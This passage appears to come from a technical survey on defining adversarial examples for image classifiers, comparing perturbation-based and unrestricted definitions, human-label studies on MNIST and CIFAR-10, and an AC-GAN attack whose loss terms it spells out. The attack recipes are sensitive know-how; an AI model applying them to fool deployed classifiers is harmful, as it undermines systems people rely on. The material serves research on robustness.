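A perfect classifier, which agrees with the oracle everywhere, returns B for 5.2 and A for 4.8. The ball around 5.2 still reaches down to 4.7, so it contains 4.8. Under the prediction-change definition, 4.8 is an adversarial example because the two predictions differ. It is also one under the corrupted-instance definition, because the prediction for 4.8 differs from the true label of 5.2, which is B. Both definitions flag every point from 4.7 up to 5, although the perfect classifier labels them all correctly. They flag none of these points for the earlier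 classifier, which gets them wrong.

A third classifier, with its boundary at 4.5 and no pocket, completes the comparison.

| | Boundary at 4, with pocket | Perfect, boundary at 5 | Boundary at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_u | 4 up to 5, and 7.0 to 7.4 | Empty | 4.5 up to 5 |
| A_p | 4 to 4.3 | Empty | Empty |
| Prediction change | 4 to 4.3 | 4.7 up to 5 | None |
| Corrupted instance | 4 to 4.3 | 4.7 up to 5 | None |
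| Error region | 4 to 4.3, and 4.7 up to 5 | None | 4.7 up to 5 |
| Test images with no corrupted instance in their ball | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Test images with no error in their ball | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Researchers usually report the second-to-last row as robust accuracy. By that measure, the perfect classifier does no better than the classifier with the pocket, and worse than one that mislabels everything from 4.5 up to 5.

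Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) stress in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that robust accuracy measures "stability rather than correctness". They illustrate the difference with an ImageNet photograph of rose hips. Adding random noise with an l∞ norm of 240/255 leaves the fruit recognisable, but another change of the same size turns the photograph into a picture of something else. A classifier that is stable under every change of that size must wrongly label the second picture "rose hip".

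The perfect classifier can do much worse than on the line. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) considers parity functions. The input is a string of bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping the bit in any one of those positions changes the true label, and a perfect classifier changes its answer to match. An attacker who can flip a single bit therefore succeeds against the perfect classifier on every input under the corrupted-instance definition, but on none under the error-region definition.

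Gourdeau and colleagues also point out that the corrupted-instance definition requires the classifier to be constant over larger regions as the ball grows. On the line, the balls around 3.8 and 5.2 touch at 4.5 once ε reaches 0.7. To score 100%, a classifier would then have to label 4.5 as both A and B, which is impossible.

This bears on the well-known claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the apparent conflict comes from an inexact definition. People, after all, seem to be both accurate and robust at recognising images. Their definition has the same conditions as A_p, with the human visual system as an example of the oracle. For tasks with two classes, and assuming that the oracle always gives the more probable label, they prove that a classifier that minimises ordinary error plus any multiple of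 adversarial error also gives the more probable label almost everywhere, so being robust does not reduce its accuracy.

Without the requirement that o(t) = o(x), their proof needs the extra condition that the oracle's label almost never changes within ε of an input. The test image 5.2 violates this condition at ε = 0.5.

### How far the definitions can diverge

Diochnos and colleagues measure the divergence on a task simple enough for exact results. The inputs are random strings of n bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which has a list of positions and outputs "yes" only if every bit on its list is 1. The learned rule is also a monotone conjunction but may have a different list. Let |c| be the length of the true list and |h| the length of the learned one. Robustness here means the average number of bits an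 attacker must flip in a random string to obtain an adversarial example.

| Definition | Average number of flips |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | \|h\|/2 + 2^(−\|h\|) |
| Corrupted instance | Between \|h\|/4 and \|h\| + 1/2 |
| Error region | Between m/16 and m + 1, where m is the smaller of \|h\| and \|c\|; infinite if the rules are identical |

In a random string, about half of the bits on the learned list are 0, so the learned rule answers "no". Changing its answer to "yes" takes about |h|/2 flips, one for each of those zeros. But an attacker who wants an error only has to make the two rules disagree, and it is usually enough to satisfy the shorter list while leaving the longer one unsatisfied.

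They then ran a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on strings of 100 bits. It starts with all 100 positions on its list. For each training example with the answer "yes", it removes the positions where that example has a 0. Suppose the true list has 20 positions. A random string satisfies it about once in a million, so the 7,232 training examples almost certainly contain no "yes", and FIND-S keeps all 100 positions. The learned rule then answers "no" to practically every string, which is almost always correct, so its accuracy is about 99.9999%.

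For true lists of 20 to 99 positions, the average over 500 runs at each length tested was roughly 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the length of the true list. With a list of 20, the same rule therefore looks five times as robust under prediction change, because changing its answer takes about 50 flips while making that answer wrong takes only about 10.

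Error-region and prediction-change robustness differ in the opposite direction when the learner succeeds. When the true list had one to eight positions, FIND-S found exactly the right rule, so no change to the input can cause an error and the error-region robustness is infinite. Under the prediction-change definition, a rule with eight positions still has a robustness of only about 4 flips.

The size of the gap depends on the learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose learned list, at their settings, never exceeds eight positions. When the true list is long, the learned list is therefore shorter, and the three measures almost coincide.

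These results concern bit strings, so they prove that the definitions can differ but don't show that they differ for images. Most researchers assume that they don't. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) treats the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions as equivalent for images and voice, on the grounds that small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, likewise judge all three definitions nearly equivalent for classifiers with high accuracy. Both judgements depend on truth proximity, a testable claim about people's labels.

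The corrupted-instance definition also has a practical advantage. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) adopts it because the error-region definition is "typically not measurable", as nobody has labels for the perturbed images. Diochnos and colleagues accept that one may have to approximate, but they want to keep the error region as the definition and treat the other two as possible estimates of it when the true label of x is unavailable. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), lets the choice depend on whether one wants a guarantee of stability or of accuracy.

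### Which definitions give a subset of A_u?

A definition is guaranteed to give a subset of A_u only if its conditions imply f(x) ≠ o(x). The conditions for A_p and the error-region definition both do. Prediction change and corrupted instance don't use the oracle's label for the new image. For the perfect classifier, A_u is empty, yet these two definitions give adversarial examples from 4.7 up to 5. A researcher can treat examples under these two definitions as members of A_u only by assuming truth proximity and, for prediction change, initial correctness.

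The guarantee requires consulting the oracle about the new image, but that alone is not enough. The definition by Wang, Gao and Qi requires that the true label stay the same and that the classifier's label change, but it doesn't require the classifier to label the original image correctly. For the classifier with its boundary at 4, moving from 4.1 to 3.9 changes the label from B to A, though both images are As. If the two images are close enough in the oracle's feature space, 3.9 meets all the definition's conditions for an adversarial example, even though the classifier labels it correctly. The condition f(t) = o(t) in A_p rules this out.

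Two more recent definitions do give subsets. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses essentially the conditions of A_p, except that the starting image can be any image, not just one from the test set. It also gives the oracle an extra label, 0, for images that show neither class, and an image with that label cannot be an adversarial example. This rule serves the same purpose as the oracle domain O.

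Muthukumar and colleagues call a change to an image an adversarial perturbation if the new image lies in the input domain, has the same true label as the original, and is misclassified. Their definition doesn't limit the size of the change, though they add a limit separately when they measure robustness. Without a limit, any misclassified image counts as long as there is a starting image with the same true label. So if the test set contains at least one image of every class, the definition picks out exactly the images in A_u. These include original images that the classifier already gets wrong, since a change of zero then meets the requirements.

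Whether perturbation-based examples are a special case also depends on the definition of "unrestricted". The SCOOTER definition by Fazlija and colleagues excludes norm-bounded changes, so it treats perturbation-based and unrestricted examples as separate kinds. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) also contrasts them, describing bounded examples as small changes to a fixed input and unrestricted ones as realistic inputs generated from scratch.

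### What robustness of one kind implies about the other

If A_u is empty, the classifier makes no errors anywhere in O, so A_p is also empty for every norm, every ε and every test set.

This is a very demanding condition, and even perfect accuracy on an unlimited supply of ordinary test images would not meet it. The textbook distinguishes the images that can occur in the data from those that people can label. A photograph of a panda with noise added is not a natural photograph, but people still recognise the panda. A classifier could agree with people on every image that can occur in the data and still mislabel the noisy panda, which would then belong to both A_p and A_u.

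The reverse implication fails. The classifier with its boundary at 4.5 has an empty A_p but is wrong about everything from 4.5 up to 5. A classifier that mislabels every test image also has an empty A_p, because a ball qualifies only if f(t) = o(t). To avoid rewarding such a classifier, Suggala and colleagues have training minimise ordinary error and adversarial error together.

Song and colleagues demonstrated the gap on real networks. They attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, the stronger of which has a proof for 94.2% of the test digits that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause an error. They generated 1,000 digits per class that this classifier mislabelled, and for 88.8% of these digits the majority of human annotators chose the intended label. This does not contradict the certificate, which does not cover digits far from the test set. Because the search kept only digits that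 the classifier got wrong, the 88.8% measures how often the generator produced the intended digit, and it should not be compared as an error rate with the 5.8% of test digits that lack a certificate.

A classifier can also have fewer errors overall but more perturbation-based ones. For example, suppose a classifier on the line is right everywhere except between 2.1 and 2.5. Its A_u has length 0.4, compared with 1.4 for the classifier with the pocket. But all its errors lie within 0.5 of the test image at 2, so its A_p also has length 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the classifier with the pocket.

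In some high-dimensional settings, though, errors near typical inputs are related to the overall error rate. For random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that if any classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can reach an error from half of all inputs. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. It follows that if fewer than half of all inputs have an error within that distance, the classifier must misclassify less than 1% of inputs. The result uses the error-region definition, so the errors may have a different true label from the starting input and need not belong to A_p.

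The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all possible bit strings, which images are not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the same pictures at different resolutions and found that each class occupies an exponentially shrinking part of the space as resolution rises. This contradicts the assumptions behind most theorems of this type, even though adversarial examples still became easier to construct at higher resolution. So for photographs, these theorems don't justify inferring from a lack of errors near the test images that errors are rare elsewhere in O.

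## Does a small perturbation guarantee that the true label stays the same?

Copying the original's label to every image in a perturbation ball is safe only if nearby images have the same true label, an assumption called truth proximity. The perturbation-based definition therefore has its own oracle problem, which it avoids only by making this assumption. Few studies check it. Those that did found that the assumption fails for many handwritten digits at perturbation limits researchers have used, and for a smaller share of CIFAR-10 photographs.

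### Errors of sensitivity and errors of invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from an oracle that assigns every image either one of the task's classes or a "garbage class", written ⊥, for images that nobody could label. The images assigned one of the task's classes make up Song and colleagues' oracle domain O. Tramèr and colleagues then define two kinds of adversarial example. Both begin with an image t that the classifier labels correctly and a new image x with ‖x − t‖ ≤ ε.

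- **Sensitivity adversarial example:** f(x) ≠ f(t). The classifier changes its answer.
- **Invariance adversarial example:** f(x) = f(t), o(x) ≠ o(t) and o(x) ≠ ⊥. The classifier keeps its answer, although the image now shows a member of another class.

The sensitivity definition is the prediction-change definition with a correctly labelled starting image, so it still assumes truth proximity. An invariance example always belongs to A_u, even without that assumption. One such example is the point 4.8 on the line, which the classifier still labelled B.

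If every image in the perturbation ball has the same true label, invariance examples, in which the true label changes but the classifier's prediction does not, can occur only outside the ball. If some images in the ball have a different true label, a classifier can pass every sensitivity test by giving the whole ball one label, even though that label is wrong for some of the images.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance adversarial examples, without any limit on distance, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a classifier that they could run backwards, from its internal values to an image. Some of these values are the class scores, and the rest play no part in the classification. By combining the scores of one image with the remaining values of another, they made pictures that looked like the second image but received exactly the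 scores of the first, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Tramèr and colleagues added the distance limit because they look only at the classifier's final answer. Without a limit, their attack would be trivial, because an attacker asked to alter an 8 could submit any ordinary digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

Without the limit, the same input can be an example of both kinds, depending on where the attacker starts. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an artificial task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it lies on. The classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. If much of an outer point's distance from the centre comes from those coordinates,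 the classifier measures too short a distance and labels the point "inner". An attacker who starts elsewhere on the outer sphere can reach this point without changing the true label, and the classifier's answer flips. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can reach it by changing only the ignored coordinates, which changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. No sensitivity attack that keeps a point on the inner sphere can succeed, so a researcher who tested only for sensitivity, and only from inner points, would find nothing wrong.

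The condition o(x) ≠ ⊥ excludes images that the change has made meaningless. Borji (2026) studies such images in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. He altered CIFAR-10 photographs by l2 distances of up to about 16 while keeping a network's answer at the original label every time. A second network, used as a stand-in for a person, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. A pilot with five people also found a gap between the first network's answers and theirs. Adversarial training gave no protection. The images in which people can no longer name anything lie outside O, like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues.

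### Why no simple distance matches the oracle

Small perturbations would always preserve the true label if every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance with this property aligned with the oracle. The usual norms are far from aligned, as the photograph of rose hips showed. In Tramèr and colleagues' example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an l2 change of 19, and random noise of that size was imperceptible. The same thing can happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

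If the distance is misaligned at an image t, no radius ε can rule out errors on both t's class and other classes. Let ε*(t) be the size of the smallest change that turns t into a member of another class. If training makes the classifier constant on a ball around t with a radius larger than ε*(t), the ball contains an image of another class, which the classifier mislabels. If the radius is smaller, the classifier may still mislabel images of t's class outside the ball. Misalignment at t means that some images of t's class are further away than ε*(t), so a ball large enough to include them also includes an image of another class.

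A better distance would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned one is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, one could classify a new image by comparing it with ten labelled images, one of each digit, and returning the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the reference 7 than to any image that is not a 7, including the other nine references. Ten examples would therefore be enough to label every possible handwritten digit correctly.

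Ordinary distance fails this test even on the line from 0 to 10, where the true label is A below 5 and B above it. Suppose the reference points are 2 for A and 9 for B. The point 5.2 is 3.2 away from 2 and 3.8 away from 9, so the nearest-neighbour rule labels it A, although its true label is B.

Conversely, a classifier that always agrees with the oracle can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. But anyone who could compute this distance would already have solved the task. It is also the extreme case of Wang, Gao and Qi's feature distance.

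The lemma bears on proposals to replace norms with perceptual distances, which are meant to match people's judgements of how alike two images look. A common one is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the internal values that a neural network computes for the two images. Such distances could still be useful despite the lemma, because alignment is a condition on all images at once, whereas a safe ball only has to exclude other classes from the neighbourhood of one test image. But we can't assume that a perceptual ball meets even this weaker condition, because two images can look alike and belong to different classes, as the 3 that became an 8 shows.

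A distance computed by a network also depends on which features that network responds to. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that LPIPS based on AlexNet, the choice in earlier work, failed to separate altered images that keep their true label from those that lose it. LPIPS based on an adversarially trained network did separate them, so the measure of whether a change preserves the true label came from the kind of classifier that researchers want to test.

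### Digits that change for people but not for classifiers

To test the assumption on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest change that gives a digit a new true label. For each test digit, their program takes the training images of other classes and rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them by amounts that should not change what they show. It then picks the result closest to the test digit. For the l0 norm, the program copies over only some of the differing patches of pixels, using a generative model to find the combination that looks most like a real digit. An 8 can become a 3 by losing one patch of ink. The successful l0 attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. For the l∞ norm, the program moves each pixel towards the other digit by at most ε.

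They made 100 images this way for the l0 norm and for each of two l∞ limits, 0.3 and 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted the true label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

| Change | Made by | Human label changed |
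|---|---|---|
| l0 | Program | 55% |
| l∞, ε = 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| l∞, ε = 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| l∞, ε = 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| l∞, ε = 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Careless labelling can't explain these figures, because all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

The program's 37% success rate understates how many digits have a label-changing image in their ball, because its search is weak. The handmade images show that at least 88% of the digits have one at ε = 0.4, and a more skilful editor might have succeeded with the rest.

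A limit of 0.4 allows so much change because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. An editor can fade an existing stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on a blank background, and people will read the digit from whatever contrast remains. At ε = 0.5, an editor could turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues described a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before passing the image to a neural network. A change of less than 0.5 can't push a fully black or white pixel across the threshold, so the classifier is very robust by the usual measure. But an image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after rounding, and the classifier then has to give both the same label.

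Trained defences had the same weakness, but less severely. On the images that people now labelled differently, a network with no defence agreed with the new label for 80% of the l0 images, 33% of the l∞ images at 0.3 and 51% of those at 0.4. A network adversarially trained at an l∞ limit of 0.3 agreed for 56%, 0% and 16%, respectively. These percentages come from small samples, because only the successful images count, but every robust network in the comparison did worse than the undefended one. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell as ε rose. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these images than an undefended network, so choosing a small ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

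### A correct proof about the wrong label

The clearest case is a certified network by Huan Zhang and colleagues. For 87% of the MNIST test digits, it is proven to keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated images at that limit, including those that people still gave the original label. The network returned the original label for 96% of them, as expected from the certificate, but its labels matched the human evaluators' on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched theirs on 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

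The proof is correct, but like every such certificate it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. The network almost never changed its answer, so its rate of agreement with people was the share of images on which people had not changed theirs.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute a network's ability to ignore such visible edits and still do well on the test set to how uniform MNIST is. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so half-faded digits that people could still read hardly occur in it. Some features therefore predict the label well without having much to do with it. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4, but a lot of ink does not make a digit an 8. Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree with people more often, though those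 trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried adding invariance examples to the training data, which requires a label for each one. Retraining an ordinary network on 500 such images labelled by the algorithm that generated them cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten human participants, accuracy was 95.0%.

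The two kinds of robustness still conflicted when human labels were used. Adversarial training alone gave 88.9% accuracy on perturbation-based examples and 57.9% on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade invariance examples. Training on both kinds of examples raised accuracy on the invariance examples to 71% but lowered it on the perturbation-based examples to 79%. Each test used only 100 images.

### Are the MNIST limits unusually large?

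A defender of small perturbations can reply that 0.3 and 0.4 are not small, since they are roughly ten times the l∞ limits used for photographs. Bunzel's 2026 comparison uses 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The reply is fair but limited, and the MNIST percentages should not be applied to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone could train networks to withstand large changes, and they expect the same trade-off on other datasets once networks become that robust. They cite earlier findings that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and that changes of 25/255 reliably mislead people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Those changes are still three or four times the current limits.

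Whether a perturbation preserves the true label also depends on the image's contrast. Addepalli and colleagues compared images with different levels of contrast and observed that low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller perturbation limits than high-contrast ones. MNIST digits have nearly the maximum possible contrast, so a given ε alters their appearance less than that of a murky photograph. A single limit for a whole dataset is therefore likely to be too large for some images and needlessly strict for others.

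Addepalli and colleagues consider perturbations of up to 8/255 imperceptible on CIFAR-10. They think attacks at 32/255 change what many images show, while a limit of 16/255 allows both altered images that keep their true label, which they call oracle-invariant, and ones that lose it, which they call oracle-sensitive. In one example, a frog altered by 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training would still teach the network to answer "frog". They blame this conflict for the drop in accuracy on unaltered images when training uses the larger limit. For one standard method, that accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

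Their alternative, oracle-aligned adversarial training, uses the ordinary procedure up to 12/255. As the limit rises from there to 16/255, it alternates between two steps:

- It attacks the network at a large radius, which tends to produce images that resemble another class. The training target is a blend of the network's output for the original and its output for the heavily altered version, so the network may partly change its answer.
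- It searches for an image that increases the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. The training target is the network's output for the original.

On CIFAR-10, their largest network kept 58.0% accuracy under strong attack at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for the leading earlier method. At 16/255, under attacks that they believe preserve the true label, it kept 35.3% compared with 30.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same for both methods.

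The improvement is real by these measures, but the method doesn't use an oracle. Addepalli and colleagues found human labelling too expensive during training, so they replaced human judgement with the network's own output in one step and with a distance computed from an averaged copy of the same network in the other. If the network misclassifies an altered image, training may reinforce the error.

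### Label changes at the current limits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether changes within the 8/255 limit preserve the true labels of CIFAR-10 images. They trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, a record at the time. The attacks succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled these altered images. The team judged an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the apparent successes and about 7% of the test set.

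They divide the invalid images into two groups. In 39% of them, which they call deceptive, most human raters chose the same label as the network instead of the original one. The rest, which they call ambiguous, no longer show any clear object. Neither group meets the conditions for a perturbation-based adversarial example. The network's labels for the deceptive images match those of most raters, so they are not errors, and the ambiguous images arguably lie outside O.

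On the deceptive images, the CIFAR-10 network's prediction changed along with people's labels, and the benchmark counted this as a failure. This is the reverse of the MNIST case, where the certified network's prediction stayed the same when people's labels changed, which counted as a success.

If people would label all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy under these attacks would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues separately extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training. With the invalid images removed, their network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the best current CIFAR-10 model may therefore be about 15 points below human performance rather than 25.

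These estimates depend on three raters who knew the project and did not always recognise even the unaltered images. Their accuracy on the altered images works out at about 64%, a quarter lower than on the originals. The study is stronger evidence that labels sometimes change at 8/255 than it is of how often they change.

The choice of network under attack matters as much as the limit on perturbation size. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs by l2 distances of up to 30, showed people each image for 0.2 seconds, and asked them to choose among nine categories. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had hardly any effect on people. Changes of size 30 designed to fool an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of human answers away from the original category. When changes of that size were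 aimed at a particular category, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

An l2 distance of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in such an image, changes each by about 20/255. The experiment therefore does not show that people's labels change at ImageNet's limit of 4/255. It does suggest why copied labels become less reliable as defences improve. An ordinary network reacts to patterns that people don't notice, so an attacker can fool it without changing what people see. A robust network relies more on the features that people use, so fooling it more often requires changing what the picture shows.

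Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports the same effect on CIFAR-100. Attacks limited to 8/255 made the defence under test classify a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly agreed with the defence. This is weak evidence, since it consists of two images and an informal poll by one of the defence's inventors. Fort's main subject is an error in other researchers' attack on the defence. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Researchers who copy the label from the original image would not detect such a mistake from the label.

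Researchers disagree on whether a perturbation of 8/255 is hard to see. Addepalli and colleagues call it imperceptible on CIFAR-10, whereas *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used it as the example of a "highly perturbed image" when explaining the task to survey participants. But a person can notice that an image has been altered and still give it the same label, so a visible perturbation does not by itself invalidate the label copied from the original image.

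With a smaller ε, a label copied from the original image is more likely to remain correct, but robustness is weaker evidence about the classifier. Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand changes of 4/255 and used BigGAN to make 1,008 images on which pairs of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two competing labels. On the images made so that it would disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be near 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

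## How does a generative model supply the missing label?

A researcher who perturbs a photograph can reuse its label, but an image generated from scratch has no original to take a label from. With a class-conditional generator g(z, y), the attacker instead chooses a class y, searches through latent codes z until the classifier assigns the generated image to some other class, and takes y as the true label. This assumes that the generator produces an image of the requested class, whereas perturbation attacks assume that a small change preserves the label.

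### What an ideal generator would do

Song and colleagues begin with a generator that meets two conditions. Every image it produces shows the requested class, so o(g(z, y)) = y, and every image in the oracle domain O is its output for some z and y. The definition of A_u then becomes

A_u = {g(z, y) : f(g(z, y)) ≠ y}

The formula no longer contains the oracle, so in principle a computer could go through all codes and classes and list every unrestricted adversarial example without asking anyone what an image shows. The first condition guarantees that everything on the list is a real error, and the second guarantees that the list is complete.

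Such a generator would contain the oracle's answers, because one could label a new image by finding the code and class that produce it. The first condition ensures that only one class fits. An ideal generator is therefore at least as hard to build as a perfect classifier, much like the aligned distance that Tramèr and colleagues considered.

A real generator can produce the wrong class. Suppose the attacker requests a 7 and the generator produces a 1. If the classifier labels the image "1", it is right, but the search records an error. If the classifier labels it "7", it is wrong, but the search misses the error because the label matches the request.

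A real generator also has no latent code for some images that people could label, so a search that finds no adversarial examples is weak evidence that the classifier is sound. People can catch images of the wrong class by checking the generator's output, but this check doesn't cover the images it can't produce.

### The AC-GAN attack

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which adds a third network, c, trained to predict the class of both real and generated images. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator scores its image as real and when c assigns the image to the requested class. The intended label therefore comes indirectly from people, because c is trained on images they labelled and its predictions are used to train the generator. The team trained the AC-GAN on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, on the assumption that an attacker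 can collect plenty of data. They trained the classifiers under attack only on the training images.

In a targeted attack, the attacker requests a source class s and wants the classifier to return a target class t. The search draws a random latent code z⁰ of m numbers, starts at z = z⁰, and adjusts z step by step to reduce the loss

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and

- L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s))
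- L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)
- L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s))

Here f(t | x) is the probability that the classifier under attack assigns to label t for image x, and c(s | x) is the probability that the auxiliary classifier assigns to label s for the same image. L₀ falls as the classifier under attack becomes more confident in the target class.

L₁ penalises moving away from the starting code. Each coordinate can move by up to ε without penalty, so with ε = 0.1, a coordinate that has moved by 0.3 adds 0.2 to the sum. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, every search for a given class might end at the same image.

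L₂ falls as c becomes more confident that the image still shows the source class. It is the only term that checks the label, and it helps only if c and f make different mistakes. Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do. Wang and colleagues, who developed AT-GAN, add that c can assign an image to the source class even if the image looks unrealistic to a person, so the attack still needs human evaluation.

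After 100 to 500 steps, the search keeps the image if f returns the target class. Otherwise it draws a new z⁰ and starts again. For an untargeted attack, L₀ uses whichever wrong class f currently rates highest.

λ₂ was set to 0 in every attack on MNIST and to 100 in the attacks on the other two datasets. So on MNIST, the auxiliary classifier helped train the generator but took no part in the search. Only the generator and the penalty on moving far from z⁰ kept an image requested as a 7 looking like a 7.

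Song and colleagues explain why such searches succeed by applying Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument to the latent code z. They assume an ideal generator, two classes, and a classifier that is right at every starting code. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in z, with weights of size about 1, moving each of the m coordinates by ε in the right direction shifts the score by about ε × m. A latent code has far fewer coordinates than an image has pixels, so fewer small changes add up, but each one can alter the whole picture.

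### Adding noise, and perturbation attacks as a special case

A second version of the attack addresses the missing images. It adds a small adjustable pattern to the generator's output:

g(z, s) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The pattern τ has one number per pixel value. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so no pixel value changes by more than ε_attack. The search adjusts z and τ together and can reach images that the generator alone cannot produce.

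This version assumes that the noise does not change the true label, so it needs truth proximity as well as a reliable generator. On MNIST, ε_attack was 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues later changed the human label of 21% to 26% of digits within that limit. Their edits were meant to change the label, though, whereas the noise only has to change the classifier's answer. In the MNIST experiment, people gave the requested label almost equally often with the noise (85.0%) and without it (85.2%).

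The noise also makes it possible to derive a perturbation attack from the generator attack. Song and colleagues replace the AC-GAN with a lookup table. Its latent code is a whole number, and g(z, s) is simply the z-th test image of class s. They then set λ₂ to 0, which removes the auxiliary classifier, and let λ₁ grow without limit, so that any move away from the randomly chosen z⁰ costs too much. With z fixed, one test image x⁰ remains, and the search can only adjust the noise so as to reduce

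−log f(t | x⁰ + ε_attack · tanh(τ))

This is a search of the l∞ ball around x⁰, with an objective similar to that of the fast gradient sign method or PGD.

A lookup table never produces the wrong class if the test labels are right, but it leaves out nearly all possible images of each class. For MNIST, it holds about 1,000 pictures of each digit. The AC-GAN offers far more pictures, but nobody has looked at them. A person has labelled each starting image in the table, and truth proximity extends that label to the rest of the ball, whereas with the AC-GAN even the starting image has only an intended label.

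### What the attack achieved in 2018

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. The certificates guaranteed that any perturbation attack with ε = 0.1 would succeed on at most 35.0% of digits for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. For each requested digit, the untargeted search without noise collected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled as a different digit. Crowd workers then labelled each image by majority vote, and the attack counted as a success if their label matched the requested digit.

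| Requested digit | Raghunathan and colleagues | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
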